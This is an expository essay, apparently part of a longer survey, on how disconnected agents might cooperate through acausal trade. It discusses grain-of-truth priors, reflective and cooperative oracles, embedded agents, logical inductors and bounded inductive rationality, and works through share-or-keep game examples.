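An agent's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the true world, including the other agents in it. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this condition in 1993 for games that the same players repeat indefinitely. They proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth and every player acts optimally given its beliefs, the players learn to predict each other and eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium.

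The condition is hard to meet. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using two players who each have a list of policies the other might follow. Player 1's best reply to its list may be a policy that player 2 has not listed. If player 2 adds it, player 2's beliefs change, and its own best reply may change to a policy that player 1 has not listed. Adding that policy to player 1's list can cause the same problem again. The players need lists that already contain each other's best replies to those lists.

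AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, uses a list of possible worlds that comes close to a list of all programs. Its prior covers every world whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and gives each one a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This *simplicity prior*, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, favors simple worlds without ruling out complex ones. AIXI then chooses the act with the highest expected reward. Even this list leaves out worlds that contain AIXI, because no program of the kind on it can compute which act AIXI chooses. Two AIXI agents would each give probability zero to the world they are in, so each would rule out the trading partners most like itself.

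Priors that contain a grain of truth are easy to construct for small classes of strategies. For example, each player can consider only the strategy that the other plays in a particular Nash equilibrium, but then the players have nothing to learn. For larger classes, game theorists mostly proved impossibility results.

### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

A halting oracle, a hypothetical device that detects whether a program ever stops, does not solve this problem because it can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult a halting oracle themselves. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

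A query consists of a program *M* and a probability *p*. The program may toss coins and consult the oracle, and it must eventually return 1 or 0. An oracle is *reflective* if its answers follow these rules:

- If *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1.
- If *M* returns 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

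The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answered 1 more than half the time, the program would return 1 less than half the time, but then the oracle should always answer 0. If it answered 1 less than half the time, the program would return 1 more than half the time, but then the oracle should always answer 1. The oracle must therefore answer 1 exactly half the time. The program then returns 1 with probability 1/2, so the oracle may answer at random.

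This also resolves the earlier example in which one agent shares if and only if the other shares, and the other shares if and only if the first keeps. If each agent asks the oracle whether its partner is more likely than not to share, the only consistent result is that each shares with probability 1/2, so each has an expected payoff of 3.5.

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate by a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The list gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the probability that each program returns 1. They then map each list to the set of lists that would be correct responses to it. When a program's probability equals the threshold in a query, every answer probability is correct, so this set is convex. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that, for a map of this kind, some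 list is a correct response to itself, and that list describes a reflective oracle.

The theorem does not show that there is only one reflective oracle. Suppose each agent shares when the oracle indicates that its partner is more likely than not to share. Three results are then consistent, and which one occurs depends on the oracle: both agents certainly share, both certainly keep, or each shares with probability one half.

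### Why causal agents still keep

Fallenstein and colleagues used their oracle to build agents that follow causal decision theory. The agent needs to know which act has the higher expected utility, but it can't find out by running the world, because the world may contain other agents that are trying to run it too. Instead, the agent asks the oracle about a program *E* that returns 1 with probability

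(*u*(share) − *u*(keep) + 1)/2.

Here *u* is the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, that results from replacing the agent's output with the act in question. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when sharing is better, so the agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2 and shares if the answer is 1.

We put share-or-keep on this scale by subtracting 2 from each payoff and dividing by 3. Sharing is then worse than keeping by 1/3 whatever the other agent does, so *E* returns 1 with probability 1/3. Every reflective oracle must answer 0, and both agents keep, even if they are exact copies.

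In general, the agents' acts form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries reflectively. Fallenstein and colleagues see this as a foundation for classical game theory, since the players are ordinary parts of the world and need not be listed separately. The oracle's random answers let players randomize their acts, as *mixed* equilibria require.

Every Nash equilibrium also has a reflective oracle that produces it. In Hi-Lo, three equally correct oracles lead to different outcomes. One makes both players choose "high", for 2 each, and another makes both choose "low", for 1 each. With the third, each player chooses "high" with probability 1/3, and their expected payoff is only 2/3 each.

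### Learning to predict each other

These agents know the world they are playing in, except for any uncertainty already included in their world program. Solving the grain-of-truth problem requires agents that learn. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein published the first solution for a large class of strategies. They considered agents that do not know what game they are in and use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent repeatedly draws a world at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as would be best in that world.

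*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) revises and extends this work. Leike and Taylor are co-authors and now think the 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The newer paper constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. Players with suitable priors over this class converge to approximate Nash equilibria in known repeated games. Players that use Thompson sampling do so even in unknown computable games.

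The strategies are also *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer. Real agents could therefore approximate a reflective oracle, but without any guarantee of how close the approximation is at a given time.

None of this makes disconnected agents share. Players in this model assume that the others choose their strategies independently, so they never treat their own choice as evidence about anyone else's. Disconnected agents also have no later rounds in which to punish a defector.

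### Cooperative oracles

Since many reflective oracles exist, one might look for one that selects good outcomes. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed *cooperative oracles* to do this. Suppose the agents in share-or-keep share with probabilities *x* and *y*. Each agent has a rule for how it is willing to respond to each outcome. Its *fair set* is the set of outcomes in which its own behavior fits the rule.

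For example, the first agent might accept only outcomes where it shares no more often than the second, so its fair set is all outcomes with *x* ≤ *y*. If the second agent has the matching rule, *y* ≤ *x*, the two fair sets overlap where *x* = *y*. The method then selects a Pareto-optimal outcome among these, which here is *x* = *y* = 1, where both agents get 4.

If the agents' rules meet the continuity conditions of Kakutani's theorem, the fair sets are guaranteed to have an outcome in common, but that outcome may be poor. If each agent insists on sharing at most 80% as often as the other, the only common outcome is for both always to keep. If each is willing to share up to 25% more often than the other, many bargains remain. The first agent might always share while the second shares 80% of the time, for payoffs of 3.6 and 4.2, or the reverse. These two bargains and all those between them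 are Pareto-optimal, so the oracle still has to choose one of them.

Bystanders with preferences cause another problem. If a third party has no choices to make and its payoff is the negative of the other two agents' total, any gain for the two is a loss for the third. Every outcome with *x* = *y* then becomes Pareto-optimal, including mutual keeping.

Garrabrant's solution uses a record of which players each player depends on, directly or through others. An outcome counts as an improvement if it is better for one player, harms none of the players that player depends on, and changes only those players' behavior. Neither trader depends on the bystander, so the bystander's objection doesn't count, and the method again selects mutual sharing. Garrabrant proved that any game with finitely many players has an outcome that can't be improved in this way.

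With infinitely many players, there may be no such outcome. In one example, the players form an endless line with no first member. Each wants to share as often as possible, but must share half as often as the player before it unless that player never shares. If nobody shares, any player could do better by starting a chain of sharing. If a chain has a first member, the player before that member could do better by starting the chain earlier. Garrabrant proved only that some outcome always meets a weaker condition. For each player, this condition also allows outcomes arbitrarily close to ones that cannot be improved for that player. In the example, the outcome where nobody shares meets this condition.

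The solution for bystanders is fragile. If the third party can give one of the traders even an extra ten-billionth of a unit, everyone depends on everyone, and mutual keeping is acceptable again. Garrabrant had no satisfactory way to measure degrees of dependence. Garrabrant planned to build the selection rule into a reflective oracle next, but the existence proofs concern the outcomes of games and do not show that such an oracle exists.

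### Agents that predict their own acts

Meulemans and colleagues obtain cooperation by changing how the agent learns. Their *embedded* agent has a prior over whole universes, including its own behavior, so it predicts its own acts as well as its observations. When it considers an act, it updates on that act as it would on any other evidence. After it updates on act *a*, the weight of each universe λ is proportional to *w*(λ)λ(*a*), where *w*(λ) is the universe's prior weight and λ(*a*) is the probability that the agent performs *a* in that universe. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected value under the updated weights, as EDT recommends. An ordinary, or *decoupled*, Bayesian agent updates only on what it observes.

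The agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in links its choice to the other agent's, even if no universe in its prior contains a causal link between the two choices.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent believes with probability α that its partner follows the same policy as itself, and otherwise that the partner's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Suppose a policy drawn from this prior shares with probability *x* in the first round. Then

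*q* = α + (1 − α)*x*
*r* = (1 − α)*x*

and *q* − *r* is simply α. The payoffs are those of share-or-keep, each reduced by 2, so the agent shares in a single round only if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues let the agents play repeatedly, though each agent cares only about the current round. The agents are in fact copies, but don't know it. Let *m* be the prior probability that a policy would have kept in every round so far, if the other player had also kept. After both have kept in all those rounds, the probability that the partner is a copy is

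α/(α + (1 − α)*m*),

and this is also the new value of *q* − *r*. It exceeds 1/2 when

**α > *m*/(1 + *m*).**

If α is 0.4 and *m* is 0.6 after one round, the probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.53, so the agents keep in the first round and share from the second round on. If policies that always keep have a total weight of 0.2, *m* never falls below 0.2. In that case, the agents eventually share if α is above 1/6 and otherwise keep forever.

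Disconnected agents cannot use this method to discover that they are copies, because they never observe each other's moves. For them, *m* remains 1 and the threshold remains 1/2.

Embedded agents must also be able to evaluate acts they hardly ever perform. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the prior to give every possible history a nonzero probability, which they call a *grain of uncertainty*. They note that adding one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. But this universe could affect the decision. Suppose an agent has become nearly certain that both will share, and the random universe is the only one left in which the agent might keep. Keeping would then be evidence that the partner is tossing a coin, so *r* would be 1/2 and keeping would be worth 4, almost the same as sharing.

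### Embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define two solution concepts for such agents. One is the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is optimal under its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Beliefs about acts that never occur may be wrong and may differ between agents. As in Spohn's dependency equilibrium, the value of such an act comes from a sequence of beliefs that give it positive probability.

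They prove that embedded agents converge to this kind of equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. More precisely, suppose the agents repeat a game indefinitely and observe all moves. Then for every ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs and its predictions are within ε of the truth. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. In the example of the copies, agents with a high α converge to sharing and agents with a low α converge to keeping.

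In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also use a common standard for judging acts that never occur. They all know each other's policies and a *dependency distribution*, which gives a probability to each universe they consider allowed. An agent uses the real universe to evaluate any act that has positive probability there, and the dependency distribution to evaluate any other act. If that distribution makes the two agents almost certain to act alike, mutual sharing is an embedded equilibrium, because keeping would be worth about 3. Mutual keeping is not, because sharing would be worth about 4.

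However, mutual sharing can be an embedded equilibrium even if the distribution doesn't link the agents' choices. Suppose it has each agent share 30% of the time, independently of the other. When both agents share, sharing is worth 4. Keeping never occurs, so an agent evaluates it by the distribution and expects 3.6. Mutual sharing is therefore an embedded equilibrium. Mutual keeping is one too, because an agent would then expect only 2.6 from sharing. So an embedded equilibrium in which both share doesn't by itself show that similarity justifies the sharing.

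Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to approximate embedded equilibria only for agents that all have the same mixture of universes, with the same weights. They also show that some subjective embedded equilibria lead to behavior that no embedded equilibrium produces.

In a more general setting, where agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards from experience, *any* combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent that believes any change in its behavior would be disastrous never changes, so it never finds out that it was wrong. Disconnected agents have this problem even with reasonable priors, since neither can observe anything that contradicts its beliefs about the other.

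Decoupled agents can also learn to share in this setting. If their prior includes a world that copies whatever they do, they may come to believe that sharing *causes* the partner to share. They then behave like embedded agents with the same α. Meulemans and colleagues regard this belief as causally wrong. They also think a high prior probability is easier to justify for two identical agents than for a world that copies.

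In the general setting, an agent's rewards are part of what it observes. But an acausal trader wants certain outcomes in places it will never observe, so the model would have to represent its goals in some other way.

### A universal predictor that includes its own users

The convergence theorems assume a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues introduce the *reflective universal inductor* to supply one for a very wide range of universes. This predictor averages over all programs of a certain class, which may consult an oracle about the predictor's own forecasts. Given a sequence of bits and a number *p*, the oracle answers whether the predictor gives the next bit a probability greater than *p*. Like a reflective oracle, it may answer at random only if the probability is exactly *p*.

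The oracle depends on the predictor's forecasts, which depend on the programs, which depend on the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent combination exists for every prior that gives each program a positive weight, provided a program can approximate the prior from below. The predictor converges to the truth in any universe that one of these programs generates, including universes where the agents themselves use the predictor.

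They also extend the earlier reflective oracles to embedded agents. Each approach has drawbacks. When a program never produces an output, a reflective oracle may assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, which affects the average prediction in ways unrelated to simplicity. The inductor leaves this probability out, but its programs can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per bit of output, so agents that use it can only approximate unlimited planning. These agents still converge to approximate equilibria if they look further ahead and calculate more accurately over time. Agents that always plan a fixed number of steps ahead can get stuck with a bad policy, even though their priors contain a grain of truth.

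The inductor also requires all its users to have the same prior, whereas agents that consult the same reflective oracle may have different ones.

### Does simplicity make agents similar enough?

Meulemans and colleagues argue that embedded agents should expect to resemble other agents. Agents can be similar because they have a common origin, or because they independently find the same solution to a problem. Disconnected agents would mostly be similar for the second reason. A universe in which agents resemble each other is also simpler to describe, so a simplicity prior gives it more weight.

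To make this precise, they divide each universe λ into the agent's policy π and its environment ν, which includes any other agents. The *degree of functional similarity* is

*S* = log [*w*(λ)/(*w*(π)*w*(ν))],

where *w*(π) and *w*(ν) are the total weights of all universes with that policy or that environment. The average of *S* is the *mutual information* between policy and environment, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. Roughly, *S* is the number of bits saved by describing the two together. If each takes 1,000 bits to describe but they have 900 bits in common, *S* is about 900, apart from a constant.

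They prove that a simplicity prior always makes the average positive, and that some pairs of policy and environment have an arbitrarily large *S*. Both results hold for every choice of programming language. The first proof uses a contrived family of universes in which policy and environment are built around the same function. A more general theorem covers policies and environments that follow given templates and use the same subroutines, provided one can identify them from the behavior of the whole.

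A positive average does not imply that *q* − *r* > 1/2, because the information may be irrelevant to the choice in question. Two agents could have 900 bits of arithmetic in common and differ in the one line that decides whether to share. *q* − *r* is 0 if those lines are independent and −1 if one is always the reverse of the other, even though in that case each choice completely reveals the other. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a prior with a very large *S* for some universes can make exactly the same predictions as a decoupled one.

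Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on what an agent's choice would reveal when it shares and when it keeps. Mutual information averages over how often the agent does each, so it isn't decisive either. If each agent is equally likely to share or keep, and the two tend to act alike, *q* − *r* exceeds 1/2 when each choice carries more than about 0.19 bits of information about the other. But if an agent shares only 1% of the time, with *q* at 0.75 and *r* at 0.25, its choice reaches the threshold while carrying less than 0.01 bits.

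Meulemans and colleagues give a more direct argument for a large α. A universe with two identical agents has roughly half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. If an agent's program has *n* bits, a universe with two copies of it gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, while a universe that pairs it with a specific different agent gets about 2⁻²ⁿ. However, there are up to 2ⁿ different partners of that length, so together they can have about as much weight as the copy.

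The remaining comparison is between the lengths of two short instructions, "run the same program again" and "run some other program". If the first is one bit shorter, a copy is twice as likely as an independent partner, so α is 2/3 and the agent shares. If it is one bit longer, α is 1/3 and the agent keeps. The choice of programming language can easily shift the relative lengths by this much. The share-or-keep inequality can therefore hold under the simplicity prior, but it is not guaranteed to, even before we multiply by the probability *p* that the partner exists.

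The advantage of shorter descriptions becomes decisive when agents can observe each other. If an agent sees its partner make the same long series of complicated choices as it did, the hypothesis that the partner is a copy explains this far better than the hypothesis that the partner is independent. Agents without contact never get this evidence.

### Which oracle do the agents share?

All these constructions assume that the agents consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues write that a reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for beliefs that refer to each other. The shared oracle therefore partly replaces communication between the agents.

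In the earlier example, two agents each share if their oracle assigns a probability above 1/2 to the partner sharing. If both use an oracle under which both share, they get 4 each. If both use a second oracle, under which both keep, they get 3 each. If the first agent uses the first oracle and the second agent uses the second, the first shares and the second keeps, for payoffs of 2 and 5. Each oracle is internally consistent, but the first agent's oracle describes a partner that uses that same oracle, and the real partner uses a different one. The first agent's prior covers only worlds in which programs use its own oracle, so the prior may no longer contain a grain of truth.

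Agents in the same universe might have a reason to use the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine laws of physics that a program can compute with the agent's own oracle, which makes the oracle part of the world. Agents in universes with different laws lack this reason. Real agents might share something like an oracle if they have the same learned model. Meulemans and colleagues compare the inductor to a neural network trained on interacting agents, which predicts the agents' behavior directly instead of simulating the agents simulating each other. But copies of one trained network have a common origin, which many disconnected agents lack.

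Disconnected agents could try to reason their way to a standard oracle, for example by running the simplest procedure that approximates one. But reflective oracles are defined relative to an encoding of programs as strings, and which procedure is simplest also depends on the language. Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether each prior has only one inductor, so agents that chose the same encoding and prior might still end up with different inductors. Cooperative oracles would narrow the choice by excluding outcomes that the agents could jointly improve, but several bargains could remain. If two agents' oracles selected different ones, each agent could get less than it would have under either bargain.

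## Logical induction and bounded inductive rationality: agents that learn mathematical facts

If a distant agent runs a known program on known inputs, its behavior is a mathematical fact, like the trillionth digit of π. Another agent can estimate this fact by reasoning, without an oracle or any contact with the distant agent.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow such estimates, because it requires at least as much confidence in a consequence as in whatever implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoners who have not yet worked out everything that follows from what they know.

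### Prices for unproved statements

A *logical inductor* gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities each day. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. On day *n*, anyone can buy or sell shares of a sentence φ at the price ℙₙ(φ), and each share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems, which by day *n* might include, for example, every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

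A *trader* is a rule that produces an order for each day, stating how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. The order must depend continuously on the prices so far. A trader is efficient if it can write its order for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.

A *plausible world* assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that is consistent with the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader's holdings have a value in each plausible world.

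**Logical induction criterion.** A trader *exploits* the market if the values of its holdings, across all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the proof appears, and afterwards gains 50 cents a day without limit. Traders can also profit from sentences that will never be proved. If φ and ψ are both undecidable but "φ or ψ" is a theorem, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total, but are worth at least $10 once the theorem is proved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a simpler market that paid out only on proofs would only forecast what is provable.

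To construct a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues first find prices that defeat a single trader. They raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping it between 0 and 1. They then look for prices that this adjustment doesn't change. For example, if the trader buys 0.8 − *x* shares at price *x*, that price is 0.8, where it buys nothing. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices. At these prices, the trader buys only shares that cost a full dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world.

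The algorithm then gives each efficient trader a budget and merges more and more of them into one combined trader. Each day it sets prices that leave the combined trader almost no possible profit. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

### What an inductor learns about another agent

Suppose agent B plays a series of share-or-keep games and always shares, but its program runs so slowly that a proof of "B shares in game *n*" appears only long after day *n*. If the price of this sentence on day *n* fell below 1 − ε infinitely often, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and make a profit of more than ε. The price on day *n* must therefore approach 1 as *n* grows, so the inductor learns the pattern before anyone could check it by running B's program.

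If B instead shares in 70% of games, with no pattern that an efficient trader could use, the price approaches 0.7. Inductors are also *calibrated*, meaning that among sentences priced near 80%, about 80% turn out to be true, provided that this frequency converges. It may not converge if the cases are linked. In an example adapted from *Logical Induction*, B's choices come in runs of 10, 100, 1,000 games and so on, and a digit of π that nobody can predict determines B's choice for each whole run. A price of 50% is then right for every game, but the fraction of games in which B has shared will usually be far from 50%.

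An inductor also learns what its own prices are. For example, it can price the sentence "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 0.8". If the price is below 0.8, the sentence is true and worth buying; otherwise it is false and worth selling. Since traders can't react abruptly, the price converges to 0.8. An agent that acts on its prices needs this stability because it must also price sentences about its own choices.

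### Agents that condition on their own acts

Such an agent can follow evidential decision theory. Let A be the sentence "I share in this game" and B the sentence "the other agent shares in this game". Then

*q* = ℙₙ(A and B)/ℙₙ(A)
*r* = ℙₙ(not A, and B)/ℙₙ(not A)

and the agent shares if *q* − *r* is above 1/2.

Without a further rule, the agent's beliefs about the act it rejects can be arbitrary, which is the market version of the spurious proof problem. A trader with a large budget might bet that if the agent shares, the other agent will keep. This lowers *q*, so the agent keeps. Because the bet was conditional on sharing, the trader gets its stake back and can repeat the bet the next day.

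The usual remedy is for the agent to *explore*, or occasionally act at random, at moments that traders can't predict. If the agent explores with probability 1/*n* in game *n*, it explores only about 14 times in the first million games, but it never stops exploring. A trader that makes a bad bet about sharing then loses money repeatedly until it can no longer affect the price.

However, exploration reveals what happens when the agent acts at random, which may differ from what happens when it acts deliberately. Suppose the other agent can predict everything except exploration, and copies the act it predicts. If the first agent normally keeps, it shares only when it explores. The other agent, having predicted that the first would keep, keeps too, so sharing appears to be worth only 2. The first agent never learns that sharing deliberately would earn it 4.

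An agent that normally shares does better. When it explores by keeping, it gets 5, which gives it a reason to keep on purpose. But the other agent predicts deliberate keeping, so the agent gets only 3 from it. Keeping yields 4 on average when half of it is unpredicted. The agent will therefore keep on purpose only about as often as it keeps by exploring, and will share in nearly every game.

Which of these habits an agent falls into depends on its early prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) left open whether logical inductors have good beliefs about what would follow if a false statement were true.

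### Why such agents usually keep

When agents of this kind play each other repeatedly, they converge, "more or less", to correlated equilibria, according to *Logical Time*, an informal essay by Abram Demski. The argument adapts a 1997 proof by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra about players who make calibrated forecasts:

1. Sort the games into groups in which the agent's inductor made nearly the same forecast.
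2. Apart from exploration, the agent takes an act only when the forecast, conditional on that act, makes it the best one.
3. By calibration, the other agent's acts in each group occur about as often as the inductor forecast.
4. Assume that the agent's own act carries no information about the other's. The forecast of the other's act is then the same whichever act the agent considers, so the act it takes is also best by the standards of causal decision theory.
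5. An act that is the best response to each of several forecasts is also the best response to their average. It is therefore the best response to what the other agent actually did, on average, in all the games where the agent took that act.

If this holds for every player, the long-run frequencies form a correlated equilibrium. In share-or-keep, that means both players keep. Step 4 makes *q* and *r* equal, which removes the dependence that acausal trade relies on.

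The assumption in step 4 is plausible for agents that predict each other poorly, but false for exact copies that explore at the same moments. Such copies learn that their actions always match, so they share.

The assumption also fails when one agent is a much stronger predictor. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first gets 1 if the coins differ, 0.01 if both show heads and nothing if both show tails, while the second wants them to match. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads about half the time, and the first gets about 0.5. But if the second player can predict the first except when the first explores, the first gets 0.01 when it deliberately chooses heads and nothing when it deliberately chooses tails, so it settles on heads.

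This is not a correlated equilibrium, because showing tails against an opponent that always shows heads would give a payoff of 1. The first player's inductor, however, treats the two choices as linked. The second player never shows tails if the first shows heads, but does so about 99% of the time if the first shows tails. Such a link is harmful here, but it can also sustain sharing, as it did with the earlier predictor that copied its partner's act.

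Even when the assumption holds, arbitrary details of the agents' inductors can determine which equilibrium they reach. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Suppose the first agent's inductor contains a rich trader that bets against swerving on even-numbered days, and the second's contains one that does so on odd-numbered days. The first agent then goes straight on even days and the second on odd days, and each learns to swerve when the other goes straight. An agent that explores by going straight on the other's day causes a crash, which reinforces the pattern, so it probably continues after the two traders run out of money.

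The drivers' alternation is a correlated equilibrium of Chicken but not one of its three Nash equilibria. It depends on many rounds of experience, and disconnected agents whose inductors began with incompatible habits would never learn that those habits were incompatible.

### Hypotheses that promise rewards

The theory in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses only the rewards an agent actually receives, not those it would have received by choosing differently. The paper motivates this with a choice between an option that pays 1/2 and a second option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent cannot both know what each option would pay and choose the better one, because the second option is better exactly when the agent doesn't choose it.

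The agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent tests it infinitely often by doing what it recommends. In these tests, the total reward must fall short of the total promised by an ever-growing amount.

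Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth, and the agent follows the highest bidder. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small regular allowance, so even one that has failed before eventually gets another test. In the example with two options, the agent learns to take the 1/2, because the other option yields no reward whenever the agent chooses it.

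In share-or-keep, the hypothesis "keep, and you will get at least 3" always holds, so an agent that considers it must average at least 3 in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem in the other direction. For any pattern of play that gives both agents more than 3, two agents of this kind exist whose behavior comes arbitrarily close to it.

For mutual sharing, the construction in their proof could work as follows. Both agents always estimate 3.5, and they divide the rounds at random:

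| Fraction of rounds | First agent | Second agent | Payoffs | Hypotheses tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | shares | shares | 4, 4 | none |
| 2.5% | shares | keeps | 2, 5 | the first agent's, if they recommend sharing |
| 2.5% | keeps | keeps | 3, 3 | the first agent's, if they recommend keeping |
| 2.5% | keeps | shares | 5, 2 | the second agent's, if they recommend sharing |
| 2.5% | keeps | keeps | 3, 3 | the second agent's, if they recommend keeping |

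Each agent tests only hypotheses that predict a reward above 3.5. Testing the hypothesis "keep, and you will get 5" always yields 3, so the agent can reject it. Both agents average 3.925, so they do not overestimate their rewards.

Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with standard learning methods, such as minimizing regret, which necessarily lead to mutual defection. They also distinguish it from folk theorems for repeated games, because their agents try to maximize only the current reward.

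But the theorem shows only that *some* pairs of such agents share. The agents in the proof must agree on which rounds are tests, so they need a common source of randomness. They can also reject hypotheses that are nearly true. For example, the hypothesis that sharing earns 3.9 is right in 90% of rounds, but the agents test it only when the partner keeps, so they can reject it. The criterion lets an agent choose which rounds count as tests, which is partly why so many outcomes are possible, including lopsided bargains.

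### One trade and no feedback

These results all concern the long run. A logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days, and a boundedly rational inductive agent can do anything in a finite number of rounds, so neither criterion constrains what an agent does in a single trade. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory of logical inductors also gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task.

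The results also depend on feedback. One theorem in *Logical Induction* shows that an inductor's prices for a series of cases are unbiased in the long run if an efficient program can determine how earlier cases turned out before the inductor prices the next one. The agents of Oesterheld and colleagues use the rewards they receive as feedback.

An agent that shares with a disconnected partner observes only that it got 2 from its own act instead of 3. It never finds out whether the partner added another 2, so it gets no evidence for or against the hypothesis that sharing yields 4. An agent that counted only the rewards it could observe would learn to keep rather than share.

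A logical inductor has an advantage here, because its feedback comes from calculation. If the agent knows its partner's program, the theorem prover can eventually run it to find out what the partner does. But by then it is too late to trade, because the agent's choice is no longer evidence about its partner's. If the agent has only a list of possible partners, no calculation will reveal which of them exists. To estimate *q* and *r*, the agent must generalize from other cases that it can solve.

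### Logical time

Demski's essay suggests where an agent might find such cases. A chess player may decide against moving a bishop after imagining a continuation that loses. The imagined game then influences the real one, although nobody played it. Similarly, an agent can examine smaller versions of its own problem, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. Demski calls the real game *logically later* than these versions because its outcome depends on theirs. On this view, every game is a repeated game, and agents can play tit for tat in a single round.

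For example, an agent with *n* hours to think might do whatever its partner would have done with *n* − 1 hours, and share if it has only one hour. Two such agents share for every *n*. If they instead kept when they had only one hour, they would keep for every *n*.

Demski also objects that the agents in the correlated-equilibrium argument learn from similar games but consider only the payoff of the present decision, which leads to worse results even in that decision. In a repeated game, a player is usually wise to consider what its behavior will teach the other.

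Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and does not want anyone to define it formally, except as part of a theory of logical causality. As with ordinary repetition, the folk theorem means that both agents might still nearly always defect. Predicting an agent that has more time to think is also never completely reliable unless the predictor runs that agent's whole computation. Two agents that try to predict each other are competing to be logically later, which may be unwise. In Chicken, for example, it can be better to be earlier and let the other agent adapt.

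A comment below *Logical Time* raises the further problem that agents may have no reason, or no ability, to imagine the same series of games, which is serious for disconnected agents. If one agent imagines versions of the game with less time to think and the other imagines versions with lower stakes, neither is responding to the moves that the other regards as its past.

### Disagreements about correlation

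Even allies can disagree about how strongly their choice is linked to a distant agent's. Suppose two allies who care about human happiness consider spending some resources on paperclips, hoping that a distant agent that wants paperclips will spend some of its own on happiness. One ally thinks the distant agent is 90% likely to do this if they make paperclips and 30% likely if they don't. The other thinks their choice makes almost no difference to the probability. With the payoffs of share-or-keep, the first ally would want to share, since the difference between its two probabilities, 0.6, is above 1/2, and the second would want to keep.

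The allies can't settle this by waiting, because they will either make the paperclips or not, and nothing will ever test their beliefs about the option they reject. But each ally arrived at both beliefs using general heuristics that also apply to many mathematical questions they can answer. They could compare how well their heuristics predict those answers, then trust the more successful heuristics' predictions about the distant agent.

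In a logical inductor, the traders serve as heuristics. The allies could take the traders that did best in each of their inductors and combine their bets. This takes little computation, but a trader may have done well only because its competitors were weak. A more thorough method is to run a single inductor with both sets of traders and all the mathematical facts that either ally has seen, but this takes much more computation.

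Both methods assume that heuristics that work on solved questions will also work on the unsolved one, but no theorem guarantees this in a particular case. Learning more can also destroy the opportunity to trade, because the allies might be able to acquire a good heuristic only by studying facts that also reveal what the distant agent does.

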